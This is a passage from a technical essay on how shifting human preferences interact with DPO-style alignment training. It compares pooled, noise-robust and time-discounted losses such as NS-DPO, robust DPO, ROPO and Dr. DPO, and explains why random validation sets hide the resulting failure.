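When a = 1, the predicted gap is the ideal gap of ρ, but real values of a can be much lower. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), DPO ranked 63.63% of test pairs correctly on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset with no added flips, and 55.23% when 40% of the labels were flipped. With a = 0.6, the predicted gap at ρ = 1 is 20 points, close to the gap Son and colleagues observed.

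The same formula predicts a gap of 10 points at ρ = 0.5 and 14 points at ρ = 0.7, where the two methods were level, so something else must keep the gap from appearing until ρ is higher. One possible reason is that discounting also reduces the influence of many old labels that are still correct. Half of the old labels are still correct at ρ = 0.5 and none are at ρ = 1, so this harm would offset more of the benefit at low ρ. It was probably small, though, because NS-DPO also matched DPO on UltraFeedback data without drift.

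A more likely reason is that the model could not reliably tell changed pairs from unchanged ones. Suppose people now prefer confident answers on every topic, but before the change they preferred cautious answers on half of the topics. With s = 0.8, a learner that can tell the topics apart learns the old preference on each one and scores 50% on present preferences. A learner that cannot tell them apart has to favour the same kind of answer everywhere. It chooses confident answers, because 60% of all labels favour them, and scores 100%. If people had instead preferred cautious answers on 70% of the topics before the change, only 44% of the labels would favour confident answers, so this second learner would choose cautious ones and score 0%.

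The critical value of q for this coarse learner is one half. The learner fails when ρ exceeds 0.5/s, which is 0.77 for the change at step 66 and 0.625 for the change at step 81. For the change at step 51, q reaches one half only at ρ = 1. These thresholds roughly match a separation that begins above 0.7, although the coarse learner would fail at 0.7 when the change comes at step 81.

Llama-2-7b-chat probably falls between the coarse learner and the ideal one. PairRM and ArmoRM disagree on individual answers, and their disagreements don't follow clear topic boundaries, so a model that sees each pair once has little evidence for learning where they disagree. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a stronger model would recognise the changed pairs better and learn the old preference on them more faithfully. DPO without dates could then fall behind at values of ρ well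 below 0.7.

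## Why a late change leaves recent preferences outnumbered

In the running example, annotators supply 100 labels at every time step, so the number of labels that follow each rule depends only on when the rule changes. The trained model is tested at step 101, where only the new rule counts. The table includes the three change points that Son and colleagues used on UltraFeedback, plus a very late change at step 96.

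| Change point | Labels under the old rule | Labels under the new rule | Old and new labels on changed pairs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 and 2,500 |
| Step 66 | 6,500 | 3,500 | 3,250 and 1,750 |
| Step 81 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 and 1,000 |
| Step 96 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,750 and 250 |

Only the labels in the last column are relevant to the change, because the two rules agree on all the other pairs. When the change comes at step 96, 250 of the 10,000 labels show that people have changed their minds, and 4,750 labels on the same kinds of pair contradict them. The ratio of old to new labels is 1:1 when the change comes at step 51, 4:1 at step 81, and 19:1 at step 96.

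Collecting more labels corrects the imbalance slowly, because at a constant rate the new labels equal the old ones in number only after the new preference has lasted as long as the old one did. If preferences change at step 81 and collection continues at 100 labels per step, the counts are equal at the end of step 160.

### Too small a share, and too small a number

When preferences change late in data collection, the labels that reflect the new preferences are a minority, so a learner that pools all the data adopts the old rule. The new labels are also few, so even a learner that discards every old label has little to learn from. Enlarging the dataset in the same proportions increases the number of new labels, but they remain a minority.

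Suppose questions about AI and mathematics make up 1% of the running example, or 100 pairs, one at each time step. Before step 96, 30% of people preferred the confident answer to these questions. From step 96 on, 70% do. A learner that follows the majority of the five newest labels gets the current preference wrong if three or more of them favour the cautious answer, which happens 16% of the time. A learner that follows the majority of all 100 labels almost always gets it wrong, because 95 of those labels predate the change and only about 32 of the 100 favour the confident answer.

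Suppose the developer collects five times as many labels at every step. The learner that keeps only new labels then has 25 on these questions, and its error rate falls below 2%. The pooled learner has 500 labels, of which about 160 favour the confident answer. That is still 32%, so with more labels the pooled learner is even less likely to arrive at the current preference by luck. The old share s is unchanged because the old and new counts grow by the same factor.

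When labels are independent, the typical error in an estimated share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. A learner that discards the old labels keeps a fraction 1 − s of the dataset, so its error is 1/√(1 − s) times as large as it would be if the whole dataset followed the new rule. This factor is 2.2 for a change at step 81 and 4.5 for a change at step 96. To make up for the discarded labels, the developer would need a dataset 5 times as large in the first case and 20 times as large in the second.

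A large dataset can contain many new labels and still have far more old ones. With a million pairs and a change at step 96, 50,000 labels follow the new rule. That is five times the training set of the UltraFeedback experiment, but the old labels outnumber them 19 to 1.

A learner needs more labels when the new rule is more complicated. Son and colleagues also ran a simulation in which eight numbers determined the rewards. It had 20 pairs at each of 100 time steps, and the preferences stayed fixed from step 67 on. Training on only the last 10 steps, or 200 pairs, eventually worked about as well as training on the last 33, though it took longer. A language model has to learn a preference across many topics and kinds of answer, so 200 pairs would probably be too few to learn most of the new rule.

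A developer can also pay for new labels instead of waiting for them. With 8,000 old labels and 2,000 new ones, the developer would need more than 6,000 additional pairs to give the new rule a majority. Relabelling old pairs takes half as many, just over 3,000, because each relabelled pair lowers the old count by one and raises the new count by one. If the developer knew which pairs had changed and ρ were 0.5, relabelling just over 1,500 of those would be enough.

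In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the root causes of software vulnerabilities, using equal numbers of expert labels from either all preceding years or the latest year only. The recent labels gave higher average accuracy on the following year's data for every year and number of labels tested, by 2.63 percentage points on average. Because the training sets were the same size, the advantage must come from the labels' dates. However, these are factual classifications and new kinds of vulnerability appear every year, so the gain need not mean that the correct label for any given vulnerability had changed.

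### When collection speeds up or slows down

Real projects seldom gather the same number of labels every week. If n_t is the number of labels collected at step t and c is the change point, the old share is

s = (n_1 + … + n_(c−1)) / (n_1 + … + n_(T−1))

The new rule has the majority when more than half of all labels date from step c or later. The time since the change matters only because it affects how many labels have been collected under the new rule. If changed pairs are more common at some steps than at others, n_t should count only the changed pairs.

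Suppose a developer collects 50 pairs per step for the first 80 steps, then hires more annotators and collects 300 per step for the last 20. The total is still 10,000, but a change at step 81 now leaves 4,000 old labels and 6,000 new ones. The old share is 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the pooled learner adopts the new rule even though it applied for only a fifth of the period. But if the change comes at step 91, there are 7,000 old labels and 3,000 new ones, and the learner adopts the old rule.

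As a rule of thumb, if the number of labels per step grows at a steady rate, the new rule has a majority once at least one doubling time has passed since the change, however long the earlier record is. For example, if the number of labels per step doubles every 20 steps, five successive blocks of 20 steps hold labels in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the last block holds 16 of every 31 labels, or 52%.

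Slower collection has the opposite effect. If collection runs at 120 pairs per step for 80 steps and 20 per step after that, a change at step 81 leaves 400 new labels out of 10,000, the same number as a change at step 97 under even collection. In the extreme case, a public dataset's collection ended before people changed their minds. Then s = 1, and the dates can't be used to recover the new preference because the dataset contains no labels that reflect it.

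### The experiment on helpfulness and safety

Son and colleagues tested the effect of a late change with the harmlessness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They randomly assigned each pair to one of 100 time steps and labelled the pairs with two outputs of the reward model ArmoRM, so that the more helpful answer won before the change point and the safer answer won after it. The two criteria conflict on questions such as how best to rob a store, where the more helpful answer may be more dangerous.

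The experiments used 15,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and set the changed fraction ρ to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. At about 150 pairs per step, a change at step 81 would leave roughly 3,000 labels that reward safety and 12,000 that reward helpfulness. Similarly, if a developer tightened a safety policy shortly before training, most of the archived labels would reflect the earlier policy.

The experiment compared NS-DPO, which gives older labels less weight, with DPO and IPO. IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss to pull the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target. Like DPO, it weights all labels equally, whatever their date. If a fraction p̄ of the labels on a pair favour one answer, the squared loss is lowest when that answer's implicit reward minus the other's equals (2p̄ − 1) times the target.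 This difference is negative whenever p̄ is below one half, so IPO ranks the answer with fewer labels lower, as DPO does, though by a different margin.

NS-DPO was more accurate than both, and its advantage grew as the change point moved towards the present, as it did on UltraFeedback. Son and colleagues say the gap grows because a later change leaves fewer labels that reflect the new preference.

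The shortage of new labels cannot by itself explain the widening gap, because it also makes learning harder for NS-DPO. The gap grows because the growing majority of old labels also affects DPO and IPO. With unlimited data, the size of that majority would make no difference once s passed one half. But with only a few similar pairs to learn from, the new labels are sometimes in the majority by chance. In a majority vote among five pairs, the new answer still wins on 6% of the changed pairs when s = 0.8, but on only about 0.1% when s = 0.95. These chance majorities become steadily rarer as the change comes later, which is consistent with a gap that widens gradually.

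The comparison favours NS-DPO in one respect, because Son and colleagues set its discount factor using the known change point. A developer with real data would have to estimate when people changed their minds. The experiment shows how much dates can help when the time of the change is known.

### Why a random validation set hides the failure

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, labelled pairs that they keep out of training and normally choose at random. A random sample has the same mixture of old and new labels as the training set, so a model that has learned the old rule does well on it.

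Suppose the change is large, with ρ = 0.95 and s = 0.8, and two models have each learned one of the rules perfectly. The model that follows the old rule agrees with all the old labels, which are 80% of the held-out set, and with 5% of the new labels, because the two rules agree on 5% of the pairs. Its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 81%. The model that follows the new rule agrees with all the new labels but only 5% of the old ones, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 24%.

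| Model | Accuracy on a random held-out set | Accuracy at the present |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the old rule | 81% | 5% |
| Follows the new rule | 24% | 100% |

The labels that the model with 81% accuracy gets wrong all reflect current preferences. But ordinary preference labels are noisy enough that a developer could easily attribute the missing 19 points to careless annotators. The other model's 24% accuracy looks like a bug, perhaps a dataset with its two answer columns swapped.

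The old-rule model scores 1 − ρ(1 − s) on a random held-out set, and the new-rule model scores 1 − ρs. The old-rule model leads by ρ(2s − 1), which is positive whenever s is above one half. A pooled learner adopts the old rule in training under the same condition, so the held-out check fails exactly when a developer needs it. A larger held-out set would measure the misleading lead more precisely but would not remove it. A developer who used such a set to choose between DPO and a method that discounts old labels would choose DPO.

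A version of this problem appeared in machine learning long before language models. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition competition in which Census workers wrote the training examples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with error rates below 1% on held-out examples from the Census workers did much worse on the students' writing. The competition's training and test data came from different groups of people, whereas preference drift is a difference between people's past and present choices.

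### Validating on the latest labels

A developer can instead hold out the newest labels. If the change came at step 81 and the developer holds out steps 96 to 100, all 500 validation labels follow the new rule. The old-rule model then scores about 5% and the new-rule model 100%, the same as they would score on current preferences.

Thomas and colleagues measured the value of recent validation data for other kinds of task. They tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as answering biomedical questions and classifying patents, and predicted each model's next score from its earlier ones. Using only the latest year's score gave an average error about a third smaller than using the mean of all earlier years. For choosing between models, methods that accounted for time roughly halved how often the chosen model scored more than two accuracy points below the best available one.

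Another of their tests resembles the choice between pooling and discounting. They trained some models on all web text up to a cutoff date and others on only the last five years before it. The model that scored better on the latest yearly evaluation also did better the following year in 97% of cases. With evaluations five years old, this figure fell to 51% on general web text, which is about chance. It stayed stable on biomedical and scientific papers, so how much old validation data hurts model selection depends on the domain. None of these tests used preference labels.

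A project that collects preferences in dated batches can routinely run this kind of check. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of improvement to chat models in a live product, with each reward model named after the date of its latest training batch. The project tested these reward models on later batches they had not seen. One whose training data ended on 18 November 2024 scored 0.619 and 0.546 on two newer datasets, and its successor, which was also trained on the newer data, did substantially better. The paper concludes that each batch holds fairly distinct preference patterns. Training on new batches did little to improve the models' predictions of earlier ones. The paper attributes the compatibility between batches to consistent annotation guidelines, so the batches may differ in coverage more than they contradict each other.

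Validating on the latest labels removes the most useful ones from the training data. Holding out steps 96 to 100 removes a quarter of the 2,000 labels that follow the new rule and none of the 8,000 that follow the old one, so the old share of the training data rises from 0.80 to 0.84. If the change came at step 96, the held-out set would contain every new label. The developer could then tell from the low validation scores that something had changed, but no model trained on the remaining data could have learned the new rule.

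A developer can partly make up for this by using the latest labels to choose the training settings and then retraining on the full dataset. The final model learns from the latest labels, but none of them are left to test it.

If the validation period reaches back more than twice as far as the change, most of its labels are old and the old-rule model again scores higher. With a change at step 81, the new-rule model scores 68% and the old-rule model 37% on labels from the last 30 steps. On labels from the last 50 steps, they score 43% and 62%. A very short period avoids this problem but contains few labels. The 100 labels from the last step would easily distinguish a score of 5% from one of 100%, but their standard error can be as large as 5 points, which is too large to choose between two similar models.

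Sorting a random held-out set by date also reveals the drift and removes fewer new labels from training. If the developer holds out 500 random pairs, about 100 of them date from step 81 or later, so training loses about 100 new labels instead of 500. The old-rule model scores 100% on the earlier pairs and about 5% on the later ones, a drop that can't be seen from its overall score of 81%. The check requires only that the developer kept the timestamps.

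## Where drift and random label noise come apart

When opinion on a pair reverses completely, old labels affect a stationary learner in the same way as random errors. Most changes of opinion are less complete, and checking whether they also act like random label noise requires an exact definition of that noise. Chowdhury and colleagues use the standard definition, in which each label reverses the true preference with a probability ε below one half. Flips are independent of each other, and ε is the same for every pair, regardless of its subject or date.

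The running example has an outdated-label rate of 0.4, so it can be compared with a dataset of the same size whose labels are flipped at random with ε = 0.4. Both contain about 4,000 labels that contradict the current preference. The random flips affect about 40 of the 100 labels at every time step, while the outdated labels occur at about 50 per step until step 80 and then stop.

Drift and random noise also distribute errors differently across topics. Suppose each topic has 100 labels, and people changed their minds about whole topics. Random flips would leave about 40 wrong labels on every topic, rarely fewer than 30 or more than 50. Drift would leave about 80 outdated labels on each topic where opinion changed and none on the others.

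More data therefore helps against random flips. At a flip rate of 0.4, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with 5 labels on a topic and 98% of the time with 101. More data doesn't help on the changed topics, where most labels are outdated, because drift, unlike ε, can make more than half of a topic's labels wrong.

### A distinction from 1986

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term "concept drift" to Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger. Their 1986 paper, *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, already addresses the problem of telling noise from change. It gives the example of a fox that must revise its idea of prey when rabbits' coats turn brown in summer. Similarly, signs that used to predict rain may stop working after a volcanic eruption. But even in ordinary years, rain sometimes doesn't follow a low barometer reading. Each time a prediction fails,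 the learner has to decide whether it is seeing noise or the first sign of a change.

Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond incremental processing* (1986) describes STAGGER, a program that distinguished drift from random noise by tracking the kinds of error it met. It learned concepts such as "small or circular" from examples that arrived one at a time. For each candidate description, it counted two kinds of error: matching an example outside the concept and missing one inside it. STAGGER kept a description while the errors stayed the same kind, and returned to alternatives it had set aside earlier when the kind changed. In one test, the definition of the concept changed twice. Performance fell immediately after each change, but STAGGER went on to find each new definition.

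STAGGER could do this because it processed the examples in order. Shuffling them would have mixed the errors from before and after the change, as shuffling a preference dataset does. The running counts also made the program slower to abandon a concept it had learned from many examples. Schlimmer and Granger regarded this as realistic, since animals behave the same way.

Žliobaitė does not count random deviation as concept drift, because the same source is still generating the data. The distinction is harder to make at the start of a gradual change, because the first few examples from a new source are easily mistaken for noise, as Žliobaitė notes.

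The difficulty persists in current work. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a detector that monitors only the error rate can fail to distinguish corrupted input data from real drift, so its framework offers rollback as well as retraining. In preference learning, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts "temporal variability" (the same annotator giving different judgements at different times) as noise. By Žliobaitė's rule, this is noise only if the annotator's underlying probability of making each choice has stayed the same.

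### Which changes a flip rate can reproduce

For a single pair, it is possible to calculate the flip rate that would have the same effect as a given change of opinion. Flips at a rate η would turn p_new, the share who prefer the confident answer now, into p_new + (1 − 2p_new)·η. Setting this equal to the pooled share, s·p_old + (1 − s)·p_new, and solving for η gives

η = s(p_new − p_old) / (2p_new − 1)

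The table applies this formula to several histories.

| Share preferring the confident answer, before and now | Old share s | Pooled share | Flip rate η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 90% | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 60%, then 90% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 90%, then 60% | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 10%, then 60% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| 10%, then 60% | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 90%, then 50% | 0.5 | 0.70 | none |

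If a preference reverses completely, η = s. A preference that strengthens from 60% to 90% also looks like label noise, with a flip rate of 19%. If it instead weakens from 90% to 60%, the pooled share is the same, 0.75, but no flip rate can explain it. Random flips make a preference look weaker than it is, while the old labels here make the current preference look stronger, so the formula gives a negative flip rate.

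If 60 people in 100 prefer the confident answer, flipping none of the labels gives a share of 0.6 and flipping all of them gives 0.4. A share of 0.35 would require a flip rate of 1.25, which is also impossible. If people are now evenly divided, flips leave the share at 0.5, so they cannot explain a pooled share of 0.7.

The fifth row has a possible flip rate, but it is above one half. Only 30% of the labels are old, yet the pooled data favour the cautious answer, because the old labels favoured it 90 to 10 and the new labels go against it by only 60 to 40. Here an old share just over 20% is enough to put the wrong answer first. The simpler rule, that the new preference wins whenever s is below one half, assumes that the old preference was no stronger than the new one.

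For a single pair, drift can be mistaken for random label noise only if the pooled share lies between one half and the current share, so that the old labels weaken the current majority without overturning it. Preferences that have grown stronger meet this condition, as do complete reversals with s below one half. Strong preferences that have faded do not, nor do reversals in which the old labels outweigh the new ones.

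A more flexible noise model can reproduce every row. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) allows two flip rates for each pair, one for each direction. The fade from 90% to 60% then looks as though 37.5% of the votes for the cautious answer had been recorded as votes for the confident one, with no errors the other way. But two adjustable rates can fit any pooled share, so a good fit is not evidence that errors occurred.

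Liang and colleagues argue that preference data needs only one flip rate, because swapping the positions of the two answers turns one kind of flip into the other. This is true of errors that depend on the answers' position, such as a habit of choosing the first one, but drift depends on their content. If people have come to prefer confident answers, the old labels still favour cautious ones in either order.

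Random label noise also requires the same rate, η, on every pair. In the running example, η is 0.8 on the changed pairs and 0 on the rest. Ignoring the order of labels in time, drift fits the definition only if η is the same on every pair and below one half. The simplest case is a complete reversal of preferences on all pairs, with fewer than half of the labels collected before the change.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

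If drift resembled noise closely enough, a method built to withstand noise might repair it. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed one in 2024, robust DPO, which subtracts the expected effect of the flips from the DPO loss. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded choice and L′ the loss for the opposite choice. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·L − ε·L′] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true choice has loss A and the opposite choice has loss B. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)A − εB. With probability ε the label is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − ε)B − εA. On average the B terms cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)A = (1 − 2ε)A. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives A, so the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true label.

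For a single pair with a pooled share p̄, the corrected loss is lowest at

p = (p̄ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO reverses the effect of the flips by subtracting a fraction of the loss for the opposite label. An earlier variant, conservative DPO, adds that fraction instead. With ε = 0.3, conservative DPO moves a pooled share of 0.66 closer to one half, to 0.56, whereas robust DPO moves it to 0.90.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs generated with a flip rate of 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the model's reviews averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier, the same as after ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88.

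The method requires a value for ε, which the theory assumes is known and Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation in practice. Liang and colleagues object that the loss tolerates noise only if ε exactly equals the true proportion of flips, which developers rarely know. The correction also requires more labels. Because the error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), reaching the same accuracy as with clean data takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 6 times as many when ε = 0.3.

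Robust DPO corrects one kind of drift. If every pair has reversed from 10% to 90% and the developer knows that s = 0.3, setting ε = 0.3 recovers the current share of 0.90 from the pooled share of 0.66. But a developer who knows the date of the change can discard the old labels instead. This requires a dataset only 1.4 times as large as a clean one, because 70% of the labels remain.

If only some pairs have changed, no single correction is right for all of them. On an unchanged pair where 90% of people have always preferred the confident answer, the formula with ε = 0.3 gives (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.5, which is not a probability. The loss on this pair has no minimum, so training widens the gap between the two answers for as long as it runs. A lower rate doesn't solve the problem. If half of the pairs have changed, the average flip rate is 0.15, which gives 0.73 on the changed pairs, which is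 too low, and 1.07 on the unchanged ones, which is still impossible.

The model still ranks the unchanged pairs correctly, so reward accuracy might not reveal the damage. But it predicts a unanimous preference on questions where one person in ten disagrees, and it moves further from the reference model than the current preference justifies.

When s is above one half, the assumption behind the method fails. Suppose every pair has reversed and s = 0.8, so the pooled share is 0.26. A developer restricted to flip rates below one half might choose ε = 0.2, which gives (0.26 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.10. This is the share who preferred the confident answer before the change, so the correction has recovered the old preference. Swapping all the labels first would recover the new preference, but the developer would need dates or fresh labels to know to do this.

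No choice of ε below one half can recover the current preference when outdated labels outnumber current ones, because the corrected value is above one half only when the pooled share is. Robust DPO would probably also learn the outdated preference faster. Compared with ordinary DPO, it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight with which each label pushes the model towards the recorded choice. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this speeds up learning as long as most labels are right. When most labels on a pair are outdated, the extra weight favours the old answer.

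### Losses that side with the majority

Two other methods from 2024 avoid the need to know ε. Both rely on the model's own predictions to identify suspicious labels.

DPO updates the model most strongly on labels that contradict the model's current ranking, even though such labels may well be errors. ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the loss, a regulariser, which weakens these updates when the contradiction is strong. The regulariser equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded choice. Liang and colleagues proved that, with flip rates below one half, it is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the answer most people prefer.

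ROPO then removes the labels with the largest losses, 20% of the total in the main experiments, and repeats the training. On a set of post summaries, 60% of the labels in this group had been artificially flipped, compared with 34% when the labels were ranked by DPO's loss. With Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, ROPO's win rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.7% as the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, while DPO's fell from 90.6% to 82.7%.

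The other method is Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. Its loss is

−β′ log( average of v^(1/β′) )

where v is the probability that the model gives to a recorded choice and β′ is a setting with a default value of 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the effect as a weight on each pair proportional to v^(1/β′). At the default setting, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one to which it gives 0.1. In tests on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% for robust DPO and 55.2% for ordinary DPO.

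With β′ = 1, minimising Dr. DPO's loss over the whole dataset is equivalent to minimising ROPO's regulariser. The first maximises the average probability of the recorded choices, and the second minimises the average probability of the opposite choices. If the learner can set each pair's probability separately, both are lowest when it is certain of the answer with more labels.

The table shows what each loss leads to after a complete reversal from 10% to 90%, given unlimited data.

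| Loss | Fitted probability of the confident answer, s = 0.3 | Fitted probability, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Robust DPO, with ε = 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| ROPO's regulariser, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | 1 | 0 |

All of the losses rank the answers in the same order and differ only in how far they move from the pooled share towards certainty. Moving towards certainty strengthens whichever preference has more labels, even if it is the abandoned one.

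ROPO's filter could do further harm. In the running example, a learner that has adopted the old rule disagrees with 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, the ones that record the new preference on changed pairs. These have the largest losses, so a filter that removes the 2,000 labels with the largest losses would remove all of them. ROPO partly compensates for discarded prompts by generating new answers to them, but it treats the new answers as worse than both of the original ones. The comparison between the two original answers, where people changed their minds, is still lost.

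These results describe an ideal learner. The robust losses did improve accuracy in the experiments with random flips, because real models learn from limited data and share weights between pairs. The losses might help in the same way against drift if outdated labels were a scattered minority.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 drop the assumption of a single flip rate, which brings them closer to modeling drift. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) deals with noise that depends on content and comes from several sources. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability, which a classifier estimates from features of the pair. Such a method could represent drift if the date were one of those features, but it would still need a way to tell which of the two preferences was current.

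Qu and colleagues work out that a pair-by-pair correction has to make the pooled odds match the true odds, which the learner can do by multiplying the weight of the labels on one side of a comparison. If the preference for the confident answer has risen from 10% to 90% and s = 0.3, labels for that answer would need 4.6 times the weight of labels for the cautious one. On an unchanged pair, the weights should be equal. Since the true odds are unknown, Qu and colleagues look for weights that keep the model's predictions stable when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. An outdated preference can be just as stable under rewording as a current one, so this test is unlikely to identify it.

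*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* includes an experiment in which a pair's label was more likely to be flipped if its two answers had similar reward scores. This is a reasonable model of mistakes, which are more common on close calls, but it fits drift less well, because drift can just as easily reverse a preference that was once strong.

The nearest thing to evidence on drift comes from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which trained Pythia-2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset with labels flipped according to answer length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO's reward accuracy fell below that of ordinary DPO. The accuracy of GAPO, the paper's own method, declined smoothly and remained the highest. Dr. DPO probably failed because a model can learn to prefer short answers, which makes the flipped labels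 easy to predict, and Dr. DPO then gives them more weight. Outdated labels also follow a consistent rule, the old preference, so they could mislead Dr. DPO in the same way, although the flips in this experiment did not depend on the labels' dates.

No published experiment appears to have tested robust DPO, ROPO or Dr. DPO on preferences that change over time. Son and colleagues compared their method with DPO, IPO, a version of DPO that includes the time step in the prompt and, in the simulation, training on recent data only. They did not test a noise-robust loss, although they cite robust DPO and Sayak Ray Chowdhury co-wrote both papers.

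The robust losses would be easy to add to the UltraFeedback experiment, but at all three of its change points s is about one half or higher, where an ideal learner would gain nothing from these losses. Testing a change at step 31, where s = 0.3, would show whether the losses help when outdated labels are a minority.

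## Using the dates: what discounting old labels recovers and costs

Noise-robust losses favour whichever answer has more labels. A developer who kept the timestamps can instead give recent labels more influence. NS-DPO, the method of Son and colleagues, does this by weighting the DPO loss. If an annotator chose answer a over answer b at step t, the pair adds

γ^(T − t − 1) × [ −log σ( r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b) ) ]

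to the total loss. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, T is the present, and r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. In the running example T = 101, so a label from step 100 has a weight of 1, a label from step 99 has a weight of γ, and a label from step 1 has a weight of γ^99. As γ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1 and NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

NS-DPO still estimates only the present reward for each answer. It doesn't estimate what people used to prefer or when their preferences changed. It fits the present reward to every label, including those that reflect earlier preferences, and relies on giving older labels less weight to limit the resulting error.

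The weighting comes from research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) uses exponential weights because a learner can keep up with changes only if older observations lose weight fast enough. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time decay to preference optimisation over a much shorter period, the turns of a single conversation.

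### The gradient

For each pair, training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

β × γ^(T − t − 1) × σ(−h) × [ ∇ log π(a|x) − ∇ log π(b|x) ]

where h = r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b) is the model's current margin for the chosen answer. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. As in DPO, the bracket sets the direction of the push, and σ(−h), the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice, sets its strength. NS-DPO adds only the age weight, which affects how hard a label pushes but not the direction.

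At the start of training, h is zero and σ(−h) is 0.5 for every pair. With γ = 0.95, the gradient weight is then 0.5 for a label from step 100, 0.18 for one from step 80, and 0.003 for one from step 1.

The average weight in the running example is only 0.2, so NS-DPO's total update is much smaller than DPO's at the same learning rate. Son and colleagues rescaled the gradients in their simulation to compensate for such differences.

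### A discount factor of 0.95

With γ = 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 steps. If the 100 steps covered two years, the weight would halve about every 14 weeks.

When each step has the same number of labels, the last k of 100 steps hold a fraction (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ^100) of the total weight. If preferences change at step 81, then k = 20 and the new labels hold 64.5% of the weight, although they are 20% of the labels. If preferences change at step 91, the new labels hold only 40% of the weight.

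For a pair whose preferred answer changed, NS-DPO fits a probability for the new answer equal to the new labels' share of the total weight, whereas DPO fits their share of the label count. If the change comes at step 81, NS-DPO's probability is 0.645.

Discounting lowers the apparent flip rate on changed pairs from 0.8 to 0.355. If support for the confident answer rose from 10% to 90%, DPO fits a probability of 0.26 and NS-DPO fits 0.62. NS-DPO ranks the two answers correctly, but its margin is 0.47, about a fifth of the true 2.20. If the change came at step 91, NS-DPO would fit 0.42 and still rank the formerly preferred answer first. With γ = 0.95, the new labels get more than half of the weight only if the change comes by step 87.

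A smaller γ handles later changes better but makes less use of the data. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it gives the number of equally weighted labels that would produce an estimate with the same random error.

| Discount factor γ | Weight on new labels, change at step 81 | Weight on new labels, change at step 91 | Effective sample, out of 10,000 |
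|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10,000 |
| 0.98 | 38.3% | 21.1% | 7,600 |
| 0.95 | 64.5% | 40.4% | 3,900 |
| 0.9 | 87.8% | 65.1% | 1,900 |
| 0.7 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 570 |

If preferences never changed, discounting with γ = 0.95 would leave an effective sample of about 3,900 labels and make the typical random error 1.6 times as large as with equal weights. With γ = 0.7, the error would be more than four times as large.

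### Keeping only the last few steps

A sliding window is a simpler way to use the dates. It keeps the labels from the last w steps at full weight and drops the rest. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes a window as a 100% discount on everything older than a cutoff.

If the change comes at step 81, a 20-step window keeps exactly the 2,000 new labels, and any window shorter than 40 steps contains mostly new labels. A 39-step window has about the same effective sample size as discounting with γ = 0.95, but new labels make up only 51% of the window, compared with 64.5% of the discounted weight. For a change at step 91, those shares fall to 26% and 40%. The window does better when the change is older. If it comes at step 51, a 39-step window holds no outdated labels, while discounting leaves 7% of the weight on them.

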